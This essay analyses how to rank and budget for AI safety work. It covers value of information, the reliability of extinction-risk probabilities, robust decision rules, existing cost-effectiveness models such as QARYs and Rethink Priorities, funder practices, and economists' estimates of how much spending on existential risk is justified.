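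In the misuse example, a funder who ranks by the ratio would start with safeguards, which have a ratio of 10, rather than screening, which has a ratio of 6. It would switch to screening if it learned that safeguards cut the risk by only 10%. Applying the formula to each run gives a value of $100 million for the information, putting the averages in first gives zero, and solving the original condition directly gives about $12 million. All three differ from the $175 million above because that figure also counts how much harm the funder avoids in total.

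Barrett's aim is still good, and there is a simpler way to meet it. A funder with a fixed budget can compare the expected fall in the probability of catastrophe from spending everything on protection with the expected fall from spending part of the budget on research first. This comparison also avoids putting a price on lives.

### Measures that may make things worse

The examples so far assume that a measure does some good. Some safety work could increase risk, for instance by making AI systems more useful and so speeding up the development of more dangerous ones. Suppose a research programme costs $20 million a year. There is a 70% chance that it avoids $200 million of harm, and a 30% chance that it speeds up capabilities and adds $300 million:

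Average harm avoided: 0.7 × $200 million − 0.3 × $300 million = $50 million  
Ratio: $50 million ÷ $20 million = 2.5

The average benefit would be zero if the chance of backfiring were 40% instead of 30%, even though the ratio looks respectable. Knowing in advance whether the programme would backfire is worth up to $96 million, more than three times the programme's average net benefit of $30 million. A small pilot or an outside review could therefore be a better first investment than the programme.

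Analysts should drop measures that do harm on average before ranking the rest, because negative ratios put harmful measures in the wrong order. If two measures each add $100 million of harm, one that costs $10 million has a ratio of −10 and one that costs $100 million has a ratio of −1, so the more wasteful measure ranks higher. Barrett's formula can also fail when the option chosen before research turns out to increase risk, because it can give the information a negative value in the runs where the information would have been most useful.

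In *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which Barrett co-founded, discusses the related case of a measure that reduces one risk but increases another. Nuclear power, for example, reduces climate risk but could help nuclear weapons spread. Nobody needs to estimate the size of these effects if energy conservation or renewable energy is clearly better, but someone does if nuclear power might be the best option. GCRI recommends starting with a small analysis and extending it only if it proves useful, which seems right for AI safety research whose side effects nobody has measured.

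### Are the probabilities too weak to use?

All these methods need starting probabilities, and critics doubt that anyone has a usable one for human extinction caused by AI. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, recently put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a concerned group put the risk of existential catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference.

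Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but AI risk depends on technology and politics, which no such theory covers. The third is personal judgement. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but the median expert still put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3% and the median forecaster at 0.38%.

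A good track record does not solve the problem, because success with ordinary forecasts is almost no evidence of skill with very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second never gives a figure below 1%. Telling them apart would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another. The second forecaster could rate a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times too high without anyone noticing.

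They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a guess is a poor one, particularly when some people bear much more of the burden than others. The public may not realise that the number is a guess. Valentine (2026) points out in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that people are used to probabilities from weather forecasts and surgeons, and assume that an expert's number comes from an established procedure.

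Defenders of such forecasts reply that decisions made without numbers still imply them. Suppose a government refuses to spend $100 million a year on a measure that would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe with a million deaths. At $10 million a life, the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, so the measure is worth buying if the annual probability is above 1 in 10,000. Officials who refuse because they consider it poor value are implicitly assuming a lower probability. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued similarly that if the uncertainty is so great, they cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk.

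The reply is correct, but an implied number has no more evidence behind it than a stated one. The implied number is useful in practice because officials only need to judge whether the probability is above 1 in 10,000, which is easier than the impossible task of working out the probability itself. They may also have reasons to refuse that are unrelated to probability, such as the policy's legitimacy.

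The objection is strongest against using one person's guess to justify a burdensome restriction, and much of ranking is unaffected by it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. When they republished the essay in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they wrote that the estimates had become no more rigorous but that quantitative forecasting is good in general.

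Some rankings do not depend on the disputed probability. If one measure removes 10% of a risk for $50 million and another removes 15% of the same risk for $100 million, the first removes more risk per dollar however large the risk is. The probability matters, and a single best guess of it is not enough, when a funder compares protection against extinction with protection against something like fraud, or asks whether either is worth its cost.

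Lohn proposes reporting ignorance separately. For example, a die might have a star on one visible side, blanks on two others, and three hidden sides. Only one side is known to have a star, so what Lohn calls the Belief is one in six. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is four in six. Someone judging only by the visible sides would put the probability at one in three.

An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might have strong evidence on both sides or almost none on either. Policymakers can find out which by also asking how strong the evidence is for and against. This matters for a ranking because more research is likely to help most where experts know least. But different rules for combining experts' answers can give different results. In one of Lohn's examples, the Plausibility of catastrophe is about 4% under one rule and 32% under another. A funder also can't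 decide what to buy from the two figures alone.

### Resilience and robust choice

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. They call a policy robust if it stays helpful, or at least harmless, when its main assumptions prove wrong. They favour resilience, society's capacity to deal with harm, over nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

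Their "no regret" measures include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for software developers who use AI to defend their systems. Other resilience measures, such as encouraging the release of downloadable models, would help if AI resembles earlier technologies but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, also recommends making resilience the central goal of AI policy because experts disagree so strongly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected part of a broad set of defences.

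The case for spending more on resilience is good, but "no regret" overstates it. A measure that helps a little in every possible future can still be a poor use of money if the money would have done more elsewhere. Decision theorists define regret as the difference between the outcome of a choice and the outcome of the best available choice. The minimax regret rule selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, without using probabilities.

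Take an invented choice between three policies, with net benefits in billions of dollars:

| Policy | If AI resembles earlier technologies | If AI could escape human control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to powerful AI | −40 | 100 | 45 |
| Invest in resilience | 5 | 40 | 60 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Restriction has the smallest maximum regret, so minimax regret selects it. A government that looked only at the worst outcome of each policy would choose resilience, which gains at least $5 billion in every future. If restriction gained only $70 billion in the dangerous future, the largest regret from resilience would fall to $30 billion, and minimax regret would select resilience too. Robust rules therefore do not always favour resilience, and their results depend heavily on estimates of the benefits, which may be as weak as the estimates of the probabilities.

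Minimax regret gives a far-fetched future as much influence as a likely one. In the table, restriction has the higher average benefit only if the dangerous future is more than 43% likely. A government that follows the rule acts as if it believed the danger was that likely, even though it never stated a probability.

A better approach is to find the probability at which the best policy changes and compare it with the range of credible estimates. If estimates of the dangerous future's probability range from 1% to 30%, resilience is the best of the three policies throughout, so nobody has to settle on a number. If the range extends to 60%, the disagreement could change the choice. Perfect information would be worth most, about $26 billion, to a government that put the probability at 43%, where restriction and resilience look equally good.

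## What have existing rankings of AI safety work found?

Few people have tried to rank AI safety work by cost-effectiveness, and their results are hard to compare because each group measured something different. One group asked experts how important various projects were, another counted years of research, and a third estimated how many years of human life a project might save. None used an event tree for a particular danger to work out what each safety measure would change.

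### The projects that security experts favour

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranks 68 projects that could protect AI systems from theft and sabotage or protect society from cyberattacks that use AI. Most of its senior researchers work at RAND or Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems.

They drew up 60 ideas after interviewing five experts. At a workshop, 14 experts added to the list and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated the effort each would take, which covered organisational complexity and the difficulty of coordinating people as well as money. Two researchers then searched public sources for similar work already under way. The formula was:

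Cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The 1 stands for the new project. If four groups are already working on a problem, a fifth group gets credit for 20% of the value.

The two rankings had little in common. Only one project, auditing the security of AI companies and their systems, scored in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. In this table, the first three projects are the most important and the last three are the most cost-effective:

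| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A national strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Government sharing of intelligence about threats with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Frameworks for controlling what AI agents may do | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| A public hub of AI security guidance and training materials | 8.75 | 2.29 |
| Auditing the security of AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
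| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | 18.00 | 1.27 |

The hub ranks first for cost-effectiveness because it is easy and few others are doing it. Among the 20 projects with published scores, importance varies about fivefold, while the number it is divided by varies more than 400-fold, from about 4 for the hub to about 2,000 for hardware that protects a model while it runs. The experts' views on importance therefore had little influence on the cost-effectiveness ranking.

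The importance scores are also sensitive to small changes in the ratings. Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the guide they had given the experts. A project that everyone rated 4 would score 10, while one that half the experts rated 3 and half rated 5 would score 50.5. With at most 14 people rating each project, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would raise the average by at least 6.4 points, enough to move research on writing more secure code from fifth place to first.

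A stretched scale is still reasonable because some projects are probably a hundred times as important as others, but it requires a much larger panel.

Dividing the credit equally among similar projects also gives the average return, but a funder needs the marginal return. A second hub that copied the first would add almost nothing, yet the formula would assign it half the value. The researchers also could not find secret work. In an area where they found no existing projects, counting one they had missed would halve the score.

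Irregular sells red-teaming and security audits, and its staff helped design the method. Gekker and colleagues disclose this and showed the disclosure to their independent reviewers. The conflict does not invalidate the scores, because they came from the invited experts, but it is a good reason to repeat the exercise with a method designed by people with no commercial interest in the results.

The larger problem is that nobody estimated how much harm any project would prevent, so a score of 2.29 does not mean $2.29 of harm avoided per dollar and cannot show whether the hub is worth building. The experts also rated each project separately, even though several protect against the same thefts. The ranking is most useful as a list of candidates for closer study. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues could not provide such a list because it ranked risks, not investments.

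### Counting years of research

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, commissioned models in 2023 to compare programmes that encourage people to do AI safety research, including some of its own. The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work on adversarial robustness, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. Adversarial robustness means making AI systems withstand inputs designed to mislead them.

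Other work counts for more or less. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of one. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, is worth ten times as much as research on robustness. For each participant, the calculation is:

QARYs = type of researcher × ability × the sum over a career of (time spent on research × relevance × productivity × chance of still working in AI × time discount)

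The benefit of a programme is the difference between the total with it and the total without it.

Take a social event that cost $5,200 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The model builds up its estimate in stages:

1. About 300 people attend. If the event made each person's research more relevant by 0.01 for 60 years, it would add 0.6 QARYs per person, or 180 in total.
2. Weighting the attendees by type raises the total to 400, because professors count for so much.
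3. The model assumes that the event changes people's research about five times as much as that, which raises the total to 2,100.
4. Allowing for lower productivity, people who leave the field and the lower value of later research reduces it to 150.

Dividing 150 QARYs by $5,200 gives about 29,000 QARYs per $1 million. The other programmes did far less well per dollar:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
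|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize contest | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Paying a talented scientist to study trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Paying a talented PhD student to study trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
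| ML Safety Scholars, a course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, for younger students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

A funder could not buy 29,000 QARYs by spending $1 million on parties, because there are too few researchers to invite. Returns on the workshop also fall quickly as spending rises. A $35,000 version would produce an estimated 250 QARYs, so the remaining $75,000 of the full workshop's budget adds only 110. That is about 1,500 per $1 million, less than half the workshop's average.

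The social's first-place ranking also depends on the untested assumption that one event slightly changes the research of hundreds of people for decades. The effect on each person would be too small to detect easily, but if there were no effect, the event would be worth nothing. A funder who pays a scientist to study trojans can at least check that the scientist is doing so.

The relevance weights matter just as much, and they come from the center's own judgement. In one variation, the prize contest moves from trojans to a topic that the center considers ten times as relevant, with $15,000 less in prize money, and the estimated benefit rises from 26 QARYs to 490. A funder who disagreed about the topics could therefore reverse much of the ranking, even if they agreed with the center about how the programmes work. Atlas also had aims beyond technical research, which the model does not count.

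### Is research worth more now or later?

The models treat research as 20% less valuable for each year it is delayed, on the grounds that people who join a small field early can influence everyone who comes later. At that rate, it takes six years of research done eight years from now to equal one year done today:

1 ÷ 0.8⁸ ≈ 6

Others believe that the best safety research will require studying more advanced AI systems. If research became 20% more valuable each year instead, 0.23 years of research done eight years from now would be worth as much as one year today. The value of that later work differs about 26-fold between the two views. An undergraduate halfway through a four-year degree would take roughly eight years to finish a PhD, so the choice of discount rate matters most for student programmes. Undergraduate stipends rank highest at very low discount rates. The order of the conference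 programmes is the same at every rate, because they all affect research at about the same time.

In an earlier proposal, the Global Priorities Project, a British research group, planned a model to estimate the cost-effectiveness of extra resources for AI safety, allowing for diminishing returns. According to the abstract on the Future of Life Institute's website, the best use of those resources would depend on when human-level AI arrived, how it worked, and whether a better system soon replaced it. Direct safety work would be better if human-level AI were close, while theory and building the field would be better if it were distant.

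A hypothetical example shows why the date matters so much. Suppose direct work is worth 10 units if human-level AI comes soon and 1 if it comes later, while theory is worth 2 if it comes soon and 8 if it comes later. With a 40% chance that it comes soon, theory has the higher expected value, at 5.6 units to 4.6, but with a 50% chance, direct work does, at 5.5 to 5.

The group planned to combine existing forecasts and expert estimates with a study of how well people in the past had predicted which responses to a coming problem would be useful. It is unclear what became of the project. This approach would improve on a fixed annual discount, which cannot account for the possibility that human research might suddenly matter much less after a certain date.

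### Comparing AI risk with malaria and farm animals

In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities released a model that compares projects on existential risk, global health and animal welfare. Existential risks are those that could cause human extinction or do similarly permanent damage. The model converts every benefit into years of healthy human life per $1,000 and runs 150,000 simulations to represent the uncertainty.

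A project on AI risk can help, do nothing or backfire. With one set of default values, which users can change, it has a 97.3% chance of making no difference. If it does make a difference, there is a 30% chance that it makes extinction more likely, although by only 30% as much as a success would have made it less likely. On average, the project achieves a small fraction of what a certain success would:

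2.7% × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) = 1.6%

The average is still positive, but nearly all the estimates turn negative under rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes.

The value of preventing extinction also depends largely on assumptions about how long humanity would otherwise survive and how fast it would spread through space. By default, the model counts only the next 1,000 years of life and limits the population to what the Earth can support. If users extend the period, the modeled population spreads to other star systems at a constant speed in every direction. Doubling that speed multiplies the settled volume at any later date by eight. Doubling how long the expansion lasts multiplies the total years of life by 16, if the settlements are equally dense.

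Under assumptions that Rethink Priorities considers plausible, existential risk projects have by far the highest expected value in the long term. But when the model includes a long future, the average switches between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 simulations to the next, and stabilizes only after billions of simulations. If a project prevented extinction in one simulation in a million, for example, a set of 150,000 would contain no successes 86% of the time. With exactly one success, the estimated benefit would be almost seven times too high.

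The model also draws each uncertain number independently, so an overlooked correlation could overturn the results. Rethink Priorities gives the example of projects being more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would have spread quickly, which could make their expected value hugely negative. It has no particular reason to think this correlation exists.

These problems matter less for choosing between two AI safety projects than for choosing between AI safety and malaria prevention. If both safety projects reduce the same risk of extinction, the value of the future multiplies their benefits equally and does not affect their ranking. Differences in cost, chance of success and chance of backfiring can still affect it. The model takes those as inputs, so it cannot help a funder who does not already know them.

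### How funders choose in 2026

Some philanthropic work does have a numerical standard. The global health and wellbeing teams at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) require an estimated 1,000 units of benefit per dollar, in a unit the foundation uses to compare benefits. According to the blogger Zvi (2026) in *Giving Tuesday*, the foundation's Dylan Matthews calculated that this standard would justify spending $1.7 million for a 1% chance of ending a US shipping law ten years early. Economists can estimate what the law costs, so the main uncertainty is whether a campaign would succeed.

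Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* argues that philanthropists should concentrate on the worst risks because companies have comparatively weak commercial reasons to prevent them. This supports funding the field but does not establish which grants to make.

In a separate appeal to donors, Coefficient Giving cites the 2025 forecast that epidemic risk would rise fivefold if AI matched top virologists. Later survey results gave reason to doubt that forecast.

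Time limits how carefully grantmakers can compare applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another source of money for AI safety, asks outside recommenders to assess its applicants. One of them, Zvi (2025), writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that there was no way to investigate all the promising applications seriously, even after working well beyond the required hours, and that relying heavily on rules of thumb was inevitable. The shortage may get worse. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money entering the field could take years to spend because there are too few grantmakers. (80,000 Hours gives careers advice, and Coefficient Giving is its main funder.)

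Many grantmakers narrow their options by starting from a theory of what could go wrong. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, for example, considers only work that might delay or prevent a superintelligent AI with dangerous goals, or help a safe one arrive first. This makes the remaining applications easier to compare with each other, but provides no way to compare them with work on fraud or bioterrorism, which the theory excludes.

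The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* comes closer to the principles of cost-effectiveness analysis. The fund considers what additional money would achieve, as well as how cost-effective existing work has been. Like venture capitalists, it accepts a high risk of failure when success could be very valuable. But unlike venture capitalists, who eventually learn which companies made money, a funder may never learn which grant prevented a catastrophe.

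Donors can also defer to evaluators with strong track records. Lightcone Commons, a platform that had completed its first funding round by November 2026, lets donors do this and share the cost of grants. For work on catastrophic risk, a track record can show that an evaluator picked projects that others came to admire, but it can hardly show that those projects reduced the risk.

The blogger Scott Alexander is trying to model part of this judgement. In *Open Thread 456* (October 2026), he asked people who know the field to assign values to about 80 possible accomplishments in AI safety. A second survey asks them to predict Alexander's answers. Everyone is predicting the same person, so if the predictions vary as much as the values they assigned themselves, much of the apparent disagreement may be noise. If the predictions are close together, the disagreement about values is more likely to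 be real.

Some people who like such models doubt that funders will use them. NunoSempere (2026) published *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an old review of ways to set a minimum cost-effectiveness for grants, and commented that it no longer seemed worth the effort given how idiosyncratic funding institutions are.

The budget is also uncertain. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. Many donors' wealth depends on AI, so a crash could leave multi-year projects half finished. It might also mean that dangerous AI is further away, which would change which projects are worth finishing.

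### From research years to harm avoided

The three completed attempts measure benefits at different distances from the harm that funders want to prevent:

| Attempt | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gekker and colleagues | Experts' ratings of importance | Effort and the number of similar projects |
| Center for AI Safety | Weighted years of research | Dollars |
| Rethink Priorities | Years of healthy life | Dollars |

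A QARY measures research activity rather than output, so two teams could each put in 100 QARYs and only one of them discover anything useful. The accomplishments in Alexander's survey are closer to output. Rethink Priorities estimates harm avoided, but only by assuming how much a project changes the risk.

Connecting these levels would take several kinds of evidence. A programme's organisers could test whether it produces more research by choosing among borderline applicants by lottery and comparing what the winners and losers work on two years later. Funders could assess whether the research is useful by asking AI developers which results they have adopted and how much later they would probably have found them anyway. Developers could then measure how much a new technique lowers a safeguard's failure rate, and risk modellers could put that rate into an event tree.

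Funders could start by recording the probability that each grant will reach a stated result. Within a few years, they would know whose judgement to trust, at least about research output.

The evidence need not be precise to be useful. In the invented misuse example, the improved safeguards avoid $500 million of harm a year and cost $50 million. Suppose research makes this improvement possible a year earlier, for a net gain of $450 million, and a $1 million programme produces 400 QARYs. The programme breaks even if it takes 180,000 QARYs to produce one such improvement:

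400 ÷ 180,000 × $450 million = $1 million

The talented scientist in the center's comparison would take about 2,100 years to do that much research. If developers' records suggested that improvements like this usually took a few hundred years of such work, the programme would be a good investment even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of three.

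## How much is worth spending, and what should it be taken from?

A ranking shows which measure to fund next, but a funder also has to decide when to stop. Under cost-benefit analysis, the funder stops when the next dollar would avoid less than a dollar of harm. In the invented misuse example, the funder stopped after $170 million because monitoring would then have avoided only 75 cents of harm per dollar. Nobody has a complete list of measures like that for AI as a whole, so some economists instead ask how much people would pay to be safer.

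### What a 1% risk of extinction is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) asks how much the United States should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. It begins with a comparison to Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, mainly by cutting back on economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts consider the risk from AI at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones gives the comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. The sacrifice also reduced the risk without eliminating it, since 1.3 million Americans still died.

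A second argument is based on the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger will arrive within 20 years, people could spread that sum over the period by paying about 5% of GDP a year.

But $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, and money may remove only some of it. Jones therefore needs an equation for how the probability of extinction, δ, falls as spending rises:

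δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·exp(−αNx)

- δ0 is the probability of extinction if nobody spends anything.
- φ is the share of that risk that money can remove.
- x is what each person spends, and N is the number of people.
- α is how effective the spending is.

The first term is the risk that remains however much people spend. The second term shrinks as spending grows, with each dollar removing less risk than the one before. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and the danger arrives after ten years. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it only to 0.625%.

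The best budget is reached when the well-being people lose by giving up another dollar of consumption today equals the well-being they gain from the resulting fall in risk (the first-order condition). That gain is the fall in risk multiplied by the value of the rest of people's lives. As spending rises, each further dollar removes less risk and hurts more to give up, so the loss eventually equals the gain. In Jones's baseline, this happens at 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

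Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain numbers from wide ranges. The removable share ranged from 0% to 100%, the fraction of it that spending a year's GDP would remove from 0% to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger arrives from 5 to 20 years.

| Assumptions | Average best budget | Runs with a best budget of at least 1% of GDP | Runs with a best budget of zero |
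|---|---|---|---|
| Only present people count, risk of 0–2% | 8.1% of GDP | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| One future generation also counts, risk of 0–2% | 18.4% of GDP | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Only present people count, risk of 0–10% | 20.7% of GDP | 86.5% | 12.8% |

In the first row, the right budget is between zero and 1% of GDP in fewer than 2% of runs. So in this model it is nearly always either nothing or a great deal. It is nothing when the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it.

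### Ten years of benefit and one year of cost

These budgets look too high, because the equations in the March 2025 version credit ten years of spending with lowering the risk but charge people for only one. Simple arithmetic shows the problem. In the baseline, a year's GDP lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points:

Cost per person: $85,000  
Benefit per person: 0.25% × $10 million = $25,000

Spending on those terms fails a cost-benefit test. Each expected death avoided costs $34 million, whereas airbags in American cars cost about $1.2 million per life saved, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics. Yet the baseline budget is even larger, totaling 158% of one year's GDP over the decade.

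The mismatch arises because the model treats the whole decade as one period but measures the value of people's remaining lives in single years of consumption. Jones's informal argument avoids this by spreading the $100,000 over 20 years. If the model also counts all ten years of cost, the first dollar avoids only about 42 cents of harm in the baseline, and the best budget is zero:

| Assumption | Best budget in Jones's equations | Best budget with all ten years of cost |
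|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with a risk of 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% of GDP | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk, not 50% | 12.5% of GDP | 0 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% of GDP | about 5% of GDP |
| Risk of 5% | about 33% of GDP | about 8% of GDP |

The simulations use the same equations, so their averages are too high as well. But there is still a case for spending after the correction. With the other baseline numbers unchanged, the first dollar is worth spending if the risk is above about 2.4%. The median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The result depends much more on the size of the risk than it appears to in Jones's figures.

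A government that doesn't know which simulation is right also can't just average their best budgets. Suppose the risk is 5%, and there is an even chance that spending works as in the baseline or does nothing. With all ten years of cost counted, the best budget is 8.3% of GDP if spending works and zero if it doesn't, which averages about 4%. But if the government must choose before finding out, the best budget is only 0.6%.

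### Nobody has measured what the money would buy

Jones had no data on how well spending reduces the risk, and a range of 0% to 99% for what a year's GDP could achieve allows almost any result. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) raised the same problem, asking how much risk reduction the paper assumed per dollar. The commenter also feared that spending $100 billion a year could be worse than spending nothing, because many people in the field already accuse each other of increasing the risk. The equation cannot represent that possibility, because it assumes that more spending always lowers δ.

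There might not be enough useful ways to spend a very large safety budget. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York puts all US investment in AI at about 1% of GDP and US spending on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2%. An annual safety budget of 8% of GDP would thus have been several times total US investment in AI. Lashkari also doubts that anyone can separate safety spending from AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would change how companies build AI.

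In slides from August 2025, Jones describes a much smaller sum, $100 billion a year or a third of 1% of GDP, as straightforward to justify. With the lives of 340 million Americans valued at $10 million each, spending that much for ten years would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%. Jones's own baseline implies a fall of only about 0.01 points. Even the smaller budget is therefore justified only if the risk is larger or projects work better than the baseline assumes. It is also about 8,000 times the $12 million that Open Philanthropy put into technical safety research in 2024, so nobody could run such a programme just by making existing grants bigger.

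Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, accepts that society should invest significantly but questions whether countries value the prevention of extinction as highly as Jones assumes. Asteroid defence is the test case. Chevalier estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion, and guesses that this halved the risk of a devastating strike. Over ten years, the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population would fall by 12 in a million:

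340 million people × 0.000012 = about 4,100 expected deaths avoided  
$3 billion ÷ 4,100 = about $0.75 million per death

The estimated cost per death is a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark that Chevalier takes from Jones. The estimate counts smaller asteroids that would destroy one city as if they killed everyone in the country. Without those asteroids, the cost per death is about $1.2 million, still far below the benchmark.

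Chevalier offers two explanations. People may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or they may care a lot but not press their government to spend more because they find tiny probabilities too hard to judge. Only the first would be a reason to lower the budget. The low figure is also an average, so the next dollar spent on asteroids may not be such a bargain.

The value of a statistical life can show that a safety programme is worth its cost to the Americans it protects, but a foundation that can spend its money anywhere also has to consider whether the programme is the best use of that money. Another commenter on the forum post pointed out that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for around $5,000, which is 2,000 times less than the $10 million value of a statistical life. However, those charities could not absorb hundreds of billions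 of dollars at $5,000 a life.

Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to join the Anthropic Institute, the AI company's research arm, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. Anthropic did not employ Jones when the paper came out.

### What living people's interests alone can justify

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, make a more modest case that covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. Using published estimates, they put the average American's risk of dying in one of these catastrophes at about 1% over a decade. They propose a package of measures, including AI safety research, better protective equipment and stronger nuclear safeguards. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage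 points.

Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people. If Americans faced the same odds as everyone else, the package would prevent about 190,000 expected deaths in the United States, worth $1.9 trillion at $10 million a life. The package would be worth its cost even if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by 0.021 percentage points, about a fifth of the expected reduction.

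The 0.1-point figure is also a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds that might be ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That would make the package more than 20 times as effective per dollar as spending in Jones's baseline. Some difference makes sense, because a government that starts with the most cost-effective measures should get more per dollar from its first $400 billion than from several trillion. But nobody has the evidence to settle whether the true figure is closer to theirs or to Jones's.

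Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out future generations. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, argue that extinction would also prevent an enormous number of good lives. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument is unsuitable for a democracy because it would justify extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk. In Jones's model, with all ten years of cost counted, including one future generation the size of today's population raises the best budget from zero to about 5% of GDP. Including a thousand such generations raises it to about 68%, which few voters would accept.

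Shulman and Thornley would still let governments pay for projects that mainly benefit the distant future, such as refuges to help civilisation recover, but only as far as present people are willing to fund them. That limit seems right for public money, but a private donor who cares about future people doesn't need to follow it.

### Does greater danger make prevention less attractive?

In Jones's model, a higher risk justifies a larger budget. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. People who might not live to enjoy the future prefer to consume now. If they care about their descendants, having children offsets part of this impatience, because their descendants can enjoy the future after they die. Having children doesn't offset the impatience caused by extinction risk, because extinction would kill their descendants too. In a stable population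 whose members value their descendants' lives as much as their own, the annual rate at which people discount the future equals the annual risk of extinction.

Suppose the risk of extinction is the same every year. At 0.1% a year, humanity can expect about 1,000 more years, and permanently cutting the risk by a tenth adds about 110. At 1% a year, humanity can expect about 100 more years, and the same one-tenth cut adds only about 11. The gain is smaller when the risk is higher because the remaining risk will probably end humanity soon anyway.

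The answer differs in Jones's model because the danger comes only once. Anyone who survives it lives a normal life, so prevention is worth more when the risk is higher. This model fits AI better if humanity would be fairly safe after a dangerous transition, and the other fits better if new threats would keep coming indefinitely.

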